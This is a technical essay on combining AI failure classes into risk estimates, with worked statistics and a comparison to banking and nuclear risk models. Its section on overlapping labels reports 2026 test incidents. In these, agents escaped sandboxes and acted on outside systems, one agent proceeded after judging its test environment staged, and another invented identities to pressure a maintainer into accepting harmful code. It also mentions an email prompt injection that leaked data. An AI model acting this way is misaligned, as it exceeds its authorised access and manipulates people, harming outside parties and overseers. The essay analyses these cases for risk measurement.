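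### The chance of a severe incident

Expected harm doesn't tell the board how likely a disaster is. Let λᵢ be the expected number of severe incidents a year in class i. If the classes are independent Poisson processes, which a later section questions, then

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃))

An analyst who has yearly probabilities pᵢ instead of rates can get the same answer from the chance that every class has a quiet year:

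chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

For small probabilities the result is only slightly below their sum.

The same approach works for harm above any given size x. If qᵢ(x) is the share of class i's severe incidents that do more harm than x, the class produces such incidents at a rate of λᵢ × qᵢ(x), and

chance of an incident larger than x = 1 − e^(−(λ₁q₁(x) + λ₂q₂(x) + λ₃q₃(x)))

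Hydrologists who fit separate curves for rain floods and cyclone floods combine them in the same way. Suppose a river has a 1% chance each year of a rain flood above a certain flow, and a 1% chance of a cyclone flood above that same flow. The chance of at least one such flood in a year is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%, so the 100-year flood on each curve is roughly a 50-year flood for the river.

This formula covers only single incidents. Two incidents of $60 million each would also cost the company more than $100 million in a year, and estimating the probability of such combinations usually requires simulation.

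### Adding medians and adding means

Suppose an analyst defines a severe incident as one that does more than $10 million of harm. The analyst expects 0.02 severe misuse incidents and 0.01 severe malfunctions a year, and for this example treats both rates as known. The rate of severe loss-of-control incidents is uncertain. Experts give it a median of 0.001 a year and a 95th percentile of 0.03, and the analyst assumes the rate is lognormally distributed.

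The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, so the standard deviation of the rate's logarithm is

σ = ln(0.03 ÷ 0.001) ÷ 1.645 = 2.07

and the mean is

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = 0.001 × 8.5 = 0.0085

Adding the medians gives 0.031 severe incidents a year. Adding the means gives about 0.0385, which is 24% higher.

The means are the correct choice for estimating expected incidents. If the true rates of severe loss of control at 1,000 companies followed this distribution, there would be about 8.5 such incidents a year in total, not one, because a few companies with high rates would have most of them. About two thirds of the mean comes from the 5% of cases in which the rate is above 0.03.

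The 0.031 is still the median of the total rate because the other two rates are fixed, so the true total is as likely to be above it as below it. When two classes are uncertain, adding the medians no longer gives the median of the total. For example, if there were two independent classes like severe loss of control, the higher of their two rates would exceed 0.003 half the time. The median of their sum would therefore be above 0.003, whereas their medians add up to 0.002.

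Severe loss of control makes up 3% of the total if the analyst adds medians and 22% if they add means. Its share grows further for larger harms. Suppose that 5% of severe misuse incidents, 10% of severe malfunctions and half of severe loss-of-control incidents do more than $100 million of harm. The expected number of incidents above that size is then 0.001 a year for misuse, 0.001 for malfunctions and 0.0042 for loss of control, so about two thirds of them come from loss of control, the class with the least evidence.

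The mean is also sensitive to the upper tail of the distribution, which experts know least about. If they keep the median at 0.001 but raise the 95th percentile from 0.03 to 0.1, the mean rises sixfold to 0.050, and severe loss of control becomes the largest of the three classes. Nearly two thirds of the new mean comes from rates above one severe incident a year, which are implausible after even a few years without one. Excluding those rates reduces the mean to 0.019. An analyst who uses a lognormal distribution should therefore check how much of the mean comes from implausible values.

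### Why percentiles can't be added

A board may ask for the loss in a bad year, such as the 95th percentile, which the company has a 5% chance of exceeding. Adding the failure classes' 95th percentiles doesn't give the 95th percentile of the total loss, and the result can be too high or too low.

Suppose yearly losses in each of three independent failure classes follow a bell curve with a mean of $2 million and a standard deviation of $0.5 million. Each class's 95th percentile is about $2.8 million, and the three add up to about $8.5 million. The 95th percentile of the total is only about $7.4 million, because all three classes seldom have high losses in the same year.

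Now suppose that each of three independent classes has a 4% chance of a single $10 million loss and otherwise no loss. The 95th percentile is zero for every class, so these percentiles add up to zero. But the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%, which makes the 95th percentile of the total $10 million. Severe AI incidents are more like this case, so the percentile for each class can be low even when the combined risk is serious.

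### Running the simulation

Simulation avoids both errors because it adds losses first and takes percentiles afterwards.

1. Draw one plausible value for every uncertain rate and severity.
2. Draw the number of incidents in each class from a Poisson distribution with the chosen rate.
3. Draw a size for each incident and add up the losses.
4. Record the total and each class's part of it.
5. Start again, perhaps 100,000 times.

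The average of the totals estimates expected harm. The share of runs with a severe incident estimates the chance of one, and the share with a total above $100 million estimates the chance of losing more than that in a year. In the example, the chance of at least one severe incident is 3.7%, slightly below the 3.8% that the formula gives for the mean total rate of 0.0385. The two differ because a very high rate produces several severe incidents in one year, which count only once toward the chance of having any.

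The simulation includes both the analyst's uncertainty about the rates (step 1) and random variation from year to year (steps 2 and 3). Murray and colleagues simulate only uncertainty about the inputs, so their output shows how far the expected harm might be from their estimate, not how much harm might vary from year to year. A company that wants to know whether it could survive a bad year needs to simulate both. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when extreme losses are common, and they recommend modelling such losses separately.

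The simulation adds the losses from all three classes because they can occur in the same year. But two experts who disagree about a rate can't both be right, so each run uses only one expert's estimate, as in the misuse model. If each run instead picked one of the three classes at random, the average loss would be a third of the correct figure.

When the distribution of a rate is skewed, estimating its average accurately takes many random draws. With 1,000 draws, the estimated average rate of severe loss of control would typically be wrong by about 27%, and with 100,000 draws by about 3%. More draws reduce this sampling error but can't correct a bad assumption about the distribution.

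### Forecasting the total and then dividing it

The opposite approach is to forecast the total number of incidents first and then split it by class. One team did this with the AI Incident Database, in a project that began at an AI forecasting hackathon. They fitted a Poisson regression to the yearly totals, with a change of trend in 2021 and extra weight on recent years. A second model forecast the share of each of the seven MIT risk domains, with a boost for domains whose share had recently jumped. The team then multiplied the total by the shares and made adjustments to stop any domain from shrinking.

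Estimating the total risk first and then dividing it among the classes has some advantages over adding up separate class estimates. The total is based on more incidents than any single class estimate, and the class estimates always add up to it. It also includes incidents that no class model would have covered.

The team tested the totals by forecasting each year from 2022 to 2024 using only data from earlier years. They compared these forecasts with a simple alternative that scaled the average of the previous three years by recent growth.

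| Year | Recorded incidents | Regression forecast | Simple forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | Missed by about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 128 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 160 |
| Average error | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The regression had a smaller average error than the simple forecast, but only because of 2024, since the simple forecast was closer in the other two years. All three regression forecasts were too low. The 90% ranges contained all three results, but the team had used those same years to set the width of the ranges, so this is not independent evidence that the ranges are reliable.

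The test also covered only the totals. The shares are untested and harder to forecast. Malicious actors accounted for 26% of recorded incidents in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The model predicts 25% for 2025 and 36% for 2030 (691 of 1,902 incidents).

The headline result, that incidents will increase 6- to 11-fold by 2030, uses a questionable baseline. It compares about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents with 215, which the team describes as the figure for 2025 but lists in its table as the total for 2024. Compared with the table's 2025 median of 302, the increase would be 4- to 8-fold.

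The project forecasts only recorded incidents, which the team says are an imperfect measure of AI harm. A regulator could use the forecast to plan how many people it needs to review reports. It would be a poor basis for a risk estimate because it doesn't include exposure or severity, and there are no past incidents of severe loss of control from which to estimate that class's share. The total is still a useful check on a bottom-up estimate. If the class models predict 28 recorded incidents in a year for a company that has never had fewer than 60, at least one model is wrong or a class is missing.

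### How banks combined their losses

Banks tried the bottom-up method on a large scale for operational risk, which is separate from the risk of bad loans and falling markets. The Basel II chapter *Operational Risk* defines it as the risk of losses from failed processes, people and systems or from external events, including legal penalties. Basel II was a set of international rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. Its most advanced option let a bank calculate its own requirement with an internal model, if its supervisor approved.

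The rules divide losses into seven event types, as restated in *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) by the Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators from many countries. Some of these types resemble the classes of AI failure. A deepfake fraud would be external fraud, and an accounting agent's mistaken payment would fall under execution and process management, which includes "model / system misoperation". No event type covers a system that acts against its operators' instructions. Banks also had to be able to sort losses by business line, and the standard grid of eight business lines and seven event types has 56 cells.

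The required capital had to be comparable to the 99.9th percentile of losses over one year, an amount the bank's losses should exceed once in 1,000 years. Banks needed at least five years of their own loss data, or three when they first adopted the method, so they also had to use other banks' losses, expert scenarios and information about their own controls. If they estimated categories separately, they had to add the results together unless they could justify a smaller total to their supervisor. Adding 99.9th percentiles was meant to be cautious, but it has the weakness described above.

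Banks used this freedom in very different ways. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) covers 42 banks that had adopted the method or were serious candidates for it. One bank put all its losses in a single category, nearly half used 20 categories or fewer, and two used more than 3,000. Almost all (93%) used a Poisson distribution for the number of losses, but they agreed much less on how to model the size of each loss. About a third fitted a single distribution to all losses, while 29% fitted separate distributions to ordinary and extreme losses. Some banks (29%) didn't model dependence between categories at all.

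The committee was uneasy about using either a single category or thousands. A single category gives more data for one curve but implies that every part of the bank faces the same kind of loss. It also tends to lower the capital requirement, because such models usually assume that all losses are independent. Thousands of categories are hard to define and combine. The committee suspected that the number of categories reflected modellers' preferences as much as real differences between banks, and warned that banks with similar risks could end up holding different amounts of capital. It also noted that, with very heavy-tailed losses, the capital requirement for the whole bank can exceed the sum of the requirements for the separate categories.

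### Why regulators withdrew the models

In March 2016, the Basel Committee (2016) proposed removing internal models from the rules for operational risk because the modelling was unduly complex, capital requirements varied too much between banks, and some banks held too little capital. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) adds that the wide range of modelling practices had made results hard to compare and had eroded confidence in banks' reported capital ratios. Reducing this variation was also a main aim of the final reform, the Committee's *Basel III* (2017).

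The replacement has no separate loss models. According to the Financial Stability Institute's summary, *Operational risk standardised approach* (2019), a bank starts with a baseline that depends on its size, measured from its financial statements. It then multiplies the baseline by a factor that depends on its loss component, which is 15 times its average yearly losses over the past ten years. A bank that loses €20 million in an average year has a loss component of €300 million, whether the losses came from fraud or data-entry errors.

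*Basel op risk plans 'not fit for purpose', say banks*, a Risk.net article, reports that practitioners were bitterly disappointed by the proposal and expected it to raise capital charges but lower standards of risk management. The new formula does reward better controls, but slowly. If a bank stops €5 million of fraud a year, its loss component will fall by only €7.5 million after the first year, and eventually by €75 million.

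The UK's bank regulator had a different concern about the ten-year record. According to the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association of financial firms, the regulator thought that rare, very large losses differ too much from one another to predict future ones well. It also thought that old losses become less informative as a bank's business changes. Both points apply more strongly to AI systems, which change faster than banks do.

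Banking's experience is evidence against letting companies choose their own models when the results set their obligations. A bank with a lower estimate needed less capital, and an AI developer would have a similar incentive if its estimate determined whether it could release a system. A regulator could reduce the effect of this incentive by fixing the classes, units and combination method in advance, and by requiring everyone to use the same distribution for a class without data. Banking's experience is weaker evidence against modelling classes separately, because the committee didn't compare the forecasts of banks with few categories and banks with many. Its objection concerned regulatory capital, so banks could still use such models for their own decisions.

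### Should there be one figure?

Supporters of a single figure want to compare it with a limit. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator, which requires that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. An AI developer's risks cannot be compared with a limit in this way if the developer reports them only as "low" or "moderate". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* outlines a process in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before certifying a system for deployment.

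Insurers also need a numerical risk estimate. Trout and colleagues list expected loss as one input to the price of an AI insurance policy, along with the system's specifications, the customer's sector and the risk that many customers suffer losses at once.

The objection is that a total can stay the same while the risks behind it change. Suppose better identity checks reduce severe misuse from 0.02 to 0.012 a year, while new evidence doubles the mean rate of severe loss of control from 0.0085 to 0.017. The total barely changes, from 0.0385 to 0.039 a year, but more of it now comes from loss of control, which operators may be unable to stop.

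A total also doesn't show which of its parts were measured and which were guessed. If a regulator's limit were 0.04 severe incidents a year, the company in the example would pass with a mean of 0.0385, even though there would be a 13% chance that its true rate was above the limit. If the experts had put the 95th percentile for severe loss of control at 0.1 instead of 0.03, the mean would be about 0.08 and the company would fail. The decision would then depend on a number that no data supports, however well the company had measured misuse and malfunction.

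Murray and colleagues recognise a related difficulty in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. High confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every part. They believe that ranges and simulation still allow confident statements about the total risk. This holds if the experts' ranges reflect how much they don't know, but the experts in the cyber study sometimes contradicted themselves, so their ranges may be less reliable than they look.

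Leaving out the class whose rate is a guess would be worse than including it, because the total would then treat that rate as zero. Keeping the classes separate also doesn't remove the need to compare them. A board that can fund only one safeguard still has to decide whether misuse or severe loss of control matters more, and without a common unit it decides by instinct.

Even uses that seem to require only a total often require the separate estimates. In the $2.42 million example, an insurer that excludes fraud from the policy should base its price on an expected loss of $420,000, which it can't calculate from the total. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding some losses that could hit many customers at once, such as those from a failure at an AI model provider, because over 80% of deployments rely on three providers. For the largest risks, including severe loss of control, they propose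 separate arrangements such as catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, and government support, so no single premium would cover all three classes.

I think the total is worth calculating, provided that nobody publishes it alone. The dispute is then mostly about what should appear beside it.

### Reporting the total with its parts

The simplest format is a table that gives the total, each class's contribution and the kind of evidence behind it. For the example, it would look like this:

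| Class | Evidence | Severe incidents a year (mean) | 90% range | Incidents above $100 million a year (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Crime statistics and expert estimates | 0.020 | Taken as known | 0.001 |
| Malfunction | Recorded failures and exposure | 0.010 | Taken as known | 0.001 |
| Severe loss of control | Expert judgement only | 0.0085 | 0.00003 to 0.03 | 0.0042 |
| Total | Mixed | 0.0385 | 0.030 to 0.060 | 0.0062 |

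The entire range of the total comes from one class, though in a real report misuse and malfunction would have ranges as well. The last column shows that the ranking of the classes depends on the size of harm. An analyst can extend that column into a curve for each class, showing the chance that harm exceeds each amount from $1 million upward.

It also helps to report the total under different assumptions about severe loss of control, the guessed class. Without that class, the company expects 0.030 severe incidents a year. With the experts' original distribution it expects 0.0385, and with the wider one about 0.08. If all three totals are below the limit, the disagreement about that class doesn't affect the decision. If only some are, the board should seek more evidence about severe loss of control before spending money on a better crash model.

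The UK government's National Risk Register compares risks on a grid instead of combining them into a total. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, the grid places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks by likelihood and impact. It is easy to read and doesn't suggest more precision than the evidence supports. But its cells can't be added, so it doesn't show when ten moderate risks add up to a large one. A class as uncertain as severe loss of control is also hard to place on the grid, since the highest rate in its 90% range is 900 times the lowest.

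Regulators can also set two kinds of requirement. The same paper examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. For AI, a limit on expected harm could cover misuse and malfunction, and developers would have to show separately that their safeguards rule out severe loss of control. The guessed rate would then no longer decide whether the total passes. But nobody can yet give such a guarantee for current AI systems, because their developers don't fully understand how they work. The paper therefore calls for research into systems whose safety can be proved.

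## When does dividing failures into separate populations break down?

So far, we have assumed that every incident belongs to exactly one class and is labelled correctly, and we have mostly treated the classes as independent. Real AI incidents often break these assumptions, and the resulting errors tend to be largest in the smallest class.

### Incidents that fit two classes

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted on real computer systems during security tests. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes all three cases.

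- Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, found an autonomous agent in its infrastructure in July. OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated environment while trying to solve a test problem, and they took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.
- Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained access to the live systems of outside organisations. Claude's instructions said the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.
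- The UK's AI Security Institute reported 17 unsanctioned actions in tests where it had allowed internet access. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused, and the institute reported no evidence of harm.

IST classifies all three cases as loss of control, but other labels are defensible. Claude's instructions set no limits on access, so its incidents were arguably malfunctions in which nobody intended harm and the agent did roughly what the test asked. But in one run, Claude reasoned that its action would be a real attack on the open internet, then went ahead because it concluded the environment was staged. An engineer who classifies incidents by whether containment failed would also call the Hugging Face intrusion a malfunction, because a flaw in the test environment let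 the agents out.

The table shows three cases when counted by disclosure and 21 when counted by event. The 21 events are one intrusion at Hugging Face, three Claude incidents and 17 actions in the British tests.

| What decides the label | Hugging Face | Claude | British tests | Loss of control, by disclosure | Loss of control, by event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's conduct | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control | 3 of 3 | 21 of 21 |
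| Whether it went outside its instructions | Loss of control | Malfunction | Loss of control | 2 of 3 | 18 of 21 |
| Whether containment failed | Malfunction | Malfunction | Loss of control | 1 of 3 | 17 of 21 |

The definition of an incident matters even more. If none of the 17 British actions did any harm, a list of only harmful incidents would leave them all out. Only four events would remain, and anywhere from zero to four of them could be labelled loss of control.

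Anthropic's review is unusual in giving the total number of runs examined. Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 per 100,000. But only runs with a working internet connection could have reached outside systems, so the rate among those runs was probably much higher.

A hijacked agent can count as misuse or as loss of control, depending on which test comes first. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a demonstration because no customer came to harm. If a criminal did the same, the incident could count as either misuse or loss of control.

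Such overlaps are common in their registry of 487 agent-related records. They sorted 451 of the records by ten security mechanisms, and 350 of those have more than one. Adding up the ten counts would therefore give 964 incidents instead of 451. Whether the agent itself had acted was also debatable in 113 records. By the registry's labels, 33% of the records in which an agent acted involved actual harm, but relabelling the contested records could lower that share to 27% or raise it to 42%.

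A risk analyst can run the same test by labelling every doubtful incident one way, then the other, and comparing the results. If the decision changes and there are enough incidents, it may be worth giving the overlap its own class, such as "hijacked agents". Otherwise the analyst can count each doubtful incident as half an incident in each class, which at least keeps the total right.

### A few wrong labels in a small class

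Even when an incident clearly belongs to one class, it may be recorded under another. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a headline claiming that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. When the researchers compared their records with primary sources, they corrected 76 and found two that the sources contradicted.

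Suppose the true record for a year is 200 misuse incidents, 95 malfunctions and 5 cases of loss of control, as in the earlier example. If an analyst misfiles 2% of the misuse incidents as loss of control, the misuse count falls from 200 to 196, which is easy to miss, but the loss-of-control count rises from 5 to 9, an increase of 80%. If the analyst assumes, as before, that 5% of loss-of-control incidents are severe, the expected number of severe incidents across all classes rises from 0.64 to 0.84.

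Precision and recall can correct such a count. Precision is the share of incidents given a class's label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of incidents belonging to the class that received the label.

true count ≈ labelled count × precision ÷ recall

In the example, precision is 5 ÷ 9 and recall is 1, so the corrected count is 5. If the analyst had also missed one of the five true cases, they would have labelled 8 incidents, with 50% precision and 80% recall. The corrected count would still be 8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 5.

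Precision is easy to measure in a small class because someone can read all eight incidents. Recall is much harder to measure because the missing case is somewhere among the other 292 incidents, and a random sample of 50 would include it only 17% of the time.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) applied this kind of correction to 6,639 incidents in 20 classes of security risk. Three language models voted on the labels, and a person checked 1,200 incidents. Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection, in which hostile text redirects a model, to 13% for attacks on the databases that models search.

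The reliability of the correction depends on how much checking was done. In one class, the precision estimate came from a single incident, so its 90% interval ran from 3% to 78%. If such a class had 30 labelled incidents, anywhere from 1 to 23 might be real. Lambros and Wilson had no precision checks for incidents from a database of AI harms and controversies. For most classes, they also assumed a recall of about 1% for those incidents, which implies roughly a hundred real incidents for each one correctly labelled. The corrected counts for this group therefore depend heavily on the assumed recall.

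The correction also cannot recover a category that a classifier never uses. About 38% of the hand-checked incidents belonged to none of the 20 classes, but one classifier put every incident into a class. An "other or unclear" label avoids this problem. But better labelling doesn't help where the class definitions overlap. A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits three of the 20 classes (misinformation, weaponised AI, and attacks that use images or sound to get past safeguards), and human reviewers also struggled to tell these classes apart.

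### How well people and models agree

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two people classify AI incidents involving children. On a random sample of 150, agreement was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the way the system failed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By convention, scores between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. Agreement was especially low on whether someone had used a system improperly or maliciously, which decides whether an incident counts as misuse.

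Engineers seem to agree more when they classify failures of their own systems. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), they sorted 156 incidents into four root causes, using a rulebook they had revised after a trial round. On 31 incidents that they labelled twice, agreement was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1. Agreement is probably higher partly because a configuration error leaves better evidence than a person's intentions do.

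Experts can agree closely on labels that are unsuitable for a rate model. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), two experts agreed on all 20 incidents, including four that were ambiguous. Both classified a chatbot's invention of legal citations by its consequence, legal liability, instead of its mechanism. But incidents with the same consequence can arise in different ways and have different exposure. Agreement on 20 out of 20 incidents is also compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 14%.

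Language models may agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. Mengesha and colleagues had a model and several people judge whether incidents matched a question about self-driving injuries. Agreement averaged 0.69 between the model and a person and 0.56 between two people. For chatbots and self-harm, the scores were 0.81 and 0.68. But only three or four people rated each topic, and the model agreed less with people about whether a self-driving incident was the right kind of event, scoring 0.51 against 0.80 between people.

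Some published agreement scores are likely to be too high. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) reports that agreement between a model and people on which work tasks an incident involved rose from 0.76 to 0.97 after the researchers improved the model's instructions. They measured both scores on the same 100 incidents, so the higher score doesn't show how well the instructions work on new incidents. Severity labels are uncertain too. According to Mylius, spot checks suggested that the automated severity ratings behind the MIT tracker differed from a person's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

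If the classifier changes partway through a record, its errors change too, which can look like a trend in the incidents. If the classifier is automated, the analyst can easily fix this by relabelling the whole record with one version.

### One cause behind several classes

Suppose a company expects 0.01 severe misuse incidents and 0.01 severe malfunctions in an ordinary year. In one year in ten, a weakness in the AI model it uses raises both rates to 0.1. Each class averages 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019 a year, so the expected total is 0.038. The total would be the same if the two classes had their bad years independently.

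The chance of both events in one year differs. The chance of at least one event in a year is 0.00995 at a rate of 0.01 per year and 0.0952 at a rate of 0.1 per year.

bad years coincide: 0.9 × 0.00995² + 0.1 × 0.0952² ≈ 0.0010
bad years are independent: (0.9 × 0.00995 + 0.1 × 0.0952)² ≈ 0.0003

The chance of at least one severe incident hardly changes (3.6% against 3.7%). But a company that could survive one such incident and not two would underestimate its danger by a factor of three if it assumed independence.

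The error is far larger for an insurer. If 100 customers each have one such rate, the insurer expects 1.9 severe incidents a year. The chance of eight or more in a year is about 0.1% if the customers have their bad years independently and nearly 8% if they have them together. The second assumption is more realistic when most customers depend on the same few model providers.

There is some direct evidence of shared causes. IST found the same three conditions in all the 2026 test incidents: the testers had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was a route to the internet. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Yet *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* observes that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events.

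Incident counts seldom reveal a shared cause. Suppose two classes average five incidents a month each, and a shared factor makes both rates vary by 20% around their averages. The factor adds a variance of 1 to each count and Poisson noise adds 5, so the correlation between the counts is only one sixth. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 280 months of data, or 23 years. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and infer a shared cause where none exists, because growing use or media attention can raise two unrelated counts together. A better test is to list the model provider, software and safeguards that each class depends on and look for entries that several classes share.

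### Common-cause models

Nuclear engineers estimate shared failures from data. Two backup pumps protect a plant much less than their separate failure rates suggest if the same faulty part can disable both. In the alpha-factor model, α₂ is the fraction of failure events in a pair of components that disable both.

Ma, Schroeder and Smith (2018), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, used records from US plants for 1997 to 2015, with 268 common-cause events and about 7,493 independent failures. After adjusting the data to groups of two, they obtained

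α₂ = 62.3 ÷ 3,042 ≈ 2%

This small share makes joint failure much more likely. If each of two safeguards fails once in 100 attempts, there are about 196 failure events in 10,000 attempts, and about four of those disable both safeguards. If the safeguards were independent, they would fail together only once in the same number of attempts.

The estimate of α₂ is less stable than the amount of data suggests. Earlier estimates ranged from 1.8% to 4.7%, depending on the period and method. Data for 1991 to 2005 gave 4.1%, and data for 1991 to 2007 gave 2.6%. Several reviewers check each event, but Ma and colleagues say that deciding what counts as a common-cause failure still takes engineering judgement. They also found that different types of component may have quite different factors and need separate analysis.

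AI analysts have no comparable record. The method also works better for groups of similar components than for misuse, malfunction and loss of control, which are different kinds of failure. An AI provider could apply it to its customers by recording how many each fault affected.

### Copulas

A copula adds dependence to separate class models without changing them. Perrier proposes copulas for AI systems that form part of a longer process. If F₁ and F₂ give the probability that yearly losses in two classes stay below any amount, a result called Sklar's theorem says that their joint distribution can always be written as

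F(x₁, x₂) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂))

The function C is the copula, which takes a percentile for each class's loss and gives the probability that both losses fall at or below those percentiles. If the classes are independent, C multiplies its two inputs.

The choice of copula can matter as much as the strength of the dependence. A year is extreme for a class if the class's loss that year is above its 99th percentile. Two independent classes would both be extreme in 0.01% of years. With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to about 0.13% under a Gaussian copula and about 0.29% under a t copula with four degrees of freedom. Choosing between these copulas from data would require many years in which both classes had extreme losses, and a 20-year record would probably contain none.

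Copulas are also hard to use for severe AI incidents, because they work best with continuous quantities such as costs. If a class has no severe loss in 99 years out of 100, nearly all its data are zeros, and many copulas fit them equally well. Perrier's alternative is a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure. It suits failures that develop in steps, but each probability must still be estimated from data or judgement.

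### One failure triggering another

Incidents in one class can also cause incidents in another. A fraudster might steal an employee's password, for example, and an agent using that account might then delete files. Pan and colleagues describe a model in which the rate of each kind of failure has two parts:

rate of class m now = its own baseline rate + the extra rate triggered by earlier incidents in other classes

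An earlier section described a simulation of a self-driving car's perception system, in which models that treated the parts as independent fitted worse. The parts were two-dimensional object detection, three-dimensional object detection, and localisation, which works out where the car is. Researchers injected errors into them under various weather conditions, so they knew where each error had started. The experiment shows that such errors spread between parts, but it can't show how often this happens in traffic, because the errors were injected.

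For AI agents, the effect would matter most when a company evaluates a safeguard. Suppose the company has 20 misuse incidents a year, and each triggers 0.2 loss-of-control incidents on average. Another 2 loss-of-control incidents a year arise on their own, so the yearly total for loss of control is 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 6. A model that treats the two classes as independent would also give 6 when fitted to past data. If better identity checks then halve misuse, loss of control falls to 4, but this model still predicts 6.

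The order of events can help distinguish triggering from a shared cause. Suppose 24 loss-of-control incidents happened within a week of a misuse incident, 18 of them after it and 6 before. If neither class triggered the other, the split should be roughly even, and a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The test has to use the dates on which incidents happened, because news reports of some classes arrive weeks later than others and publication dates could reverse the order.

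Failures within one class can also influence each other. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives the example of phishing attackers who learn from their first 100 failed attempts before making the next. A model that assigns each attempt a fixed, independent chance of success would underestimate the risk that one eventually succeeds.

Pan and colleagues found no long-term field record from which to estimate a triggering model for agents. Estimating one would require data on how much the agents are used, how they are connected, how their work is checked and what repairs are made after each failure.

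### Classes redrawn after seeing the data

An analyst who chooses the classes after seeing the counts may pick a division that passes a significance test only by chance. A company that wants to report less loss of control could also classify its doubtful cases by whether containment failed, which would reduce the 2026 total from 21 events to 17.

Some divisions look meaningful but mostly reflect how incidents came to light. Among registry records of generative AI systems in which the agent acted, Kumar and colleagues found actual harm in 8% of those involving AI assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. This gap is a weaker reason to model the two separately than it seems, because many of the assistant records are vulnerabilities that researchers reported before anyone came to harm, while more of the autonomous ones are accidents and attacks. When Kumar and colleagues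 gave every group in the full registry the same mix of sources, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

Besides fixing the classes in advance, the analyst can test the division on later incidents or another collection. Lambros and Wilson classified a second set of 46 incidents under the same scheme and reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. They also kept their original ranking because none of the four newer classifiers they tried met the rule they had set in advance for deciding whether one was better.

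New systems can make a sound division obsolete. IST notes reports of agents cooperating in both the Hugging Face and British cases, and none of the three classes covers failures that arise from cooperation. Disclosure rules also change. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published six more cases and a framework for regular disclosure. OpenAI warned that the cases don't show how often its models misbehave.

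When a definition has to change, the analyst should count at least one year under both rules. If the old rule gives 6 incidents and the new one gives 9, the extra 3 come from the new definition. Multiplying earlier counts by 1.5 would make them comparable with the new ones, but only if the two rules differed by the same proportion in earlier years.

### When to use a shared cause or fewer classes

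A shared-cause model is the better choice when several classes depend on the same AI model or safeguard, when their bad months still coincide after adjusting for use and publicity, or when one repair reduces incidents in all of them. In a simple version, the analyst randomly draws whether each simulated year is ordinary or bad, and then uses each class's rate for that kind of year. The frequency of bad years will often be a guess, so the analyst should try several values. In the example with two severe rates, the chance of both events in one year is 0.0019 if one year in five is bad, and 0.0004 if one year in thirty is.

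A coarser division is better when trained people can't agree on the labels, or when plausible relabelling changes a count by more than random variation would. For a class with five incidents, the standard deviation is about 2.2, so four doubtful labels could change the count by more than that. Merged classes should share a unit of exposure, such as tasks run by agents. Merging malfunction with loss of control would end the disagreement over the 2026 cases, because every row of the table would then give 21 events. The merged class would be less useful for choosing between safeguards, since better containment and tighter permissions prevent different failures. The analyst should also keep a separate estimate for severe loss of control, because averaging its severity with that of much more common failures would hide it.
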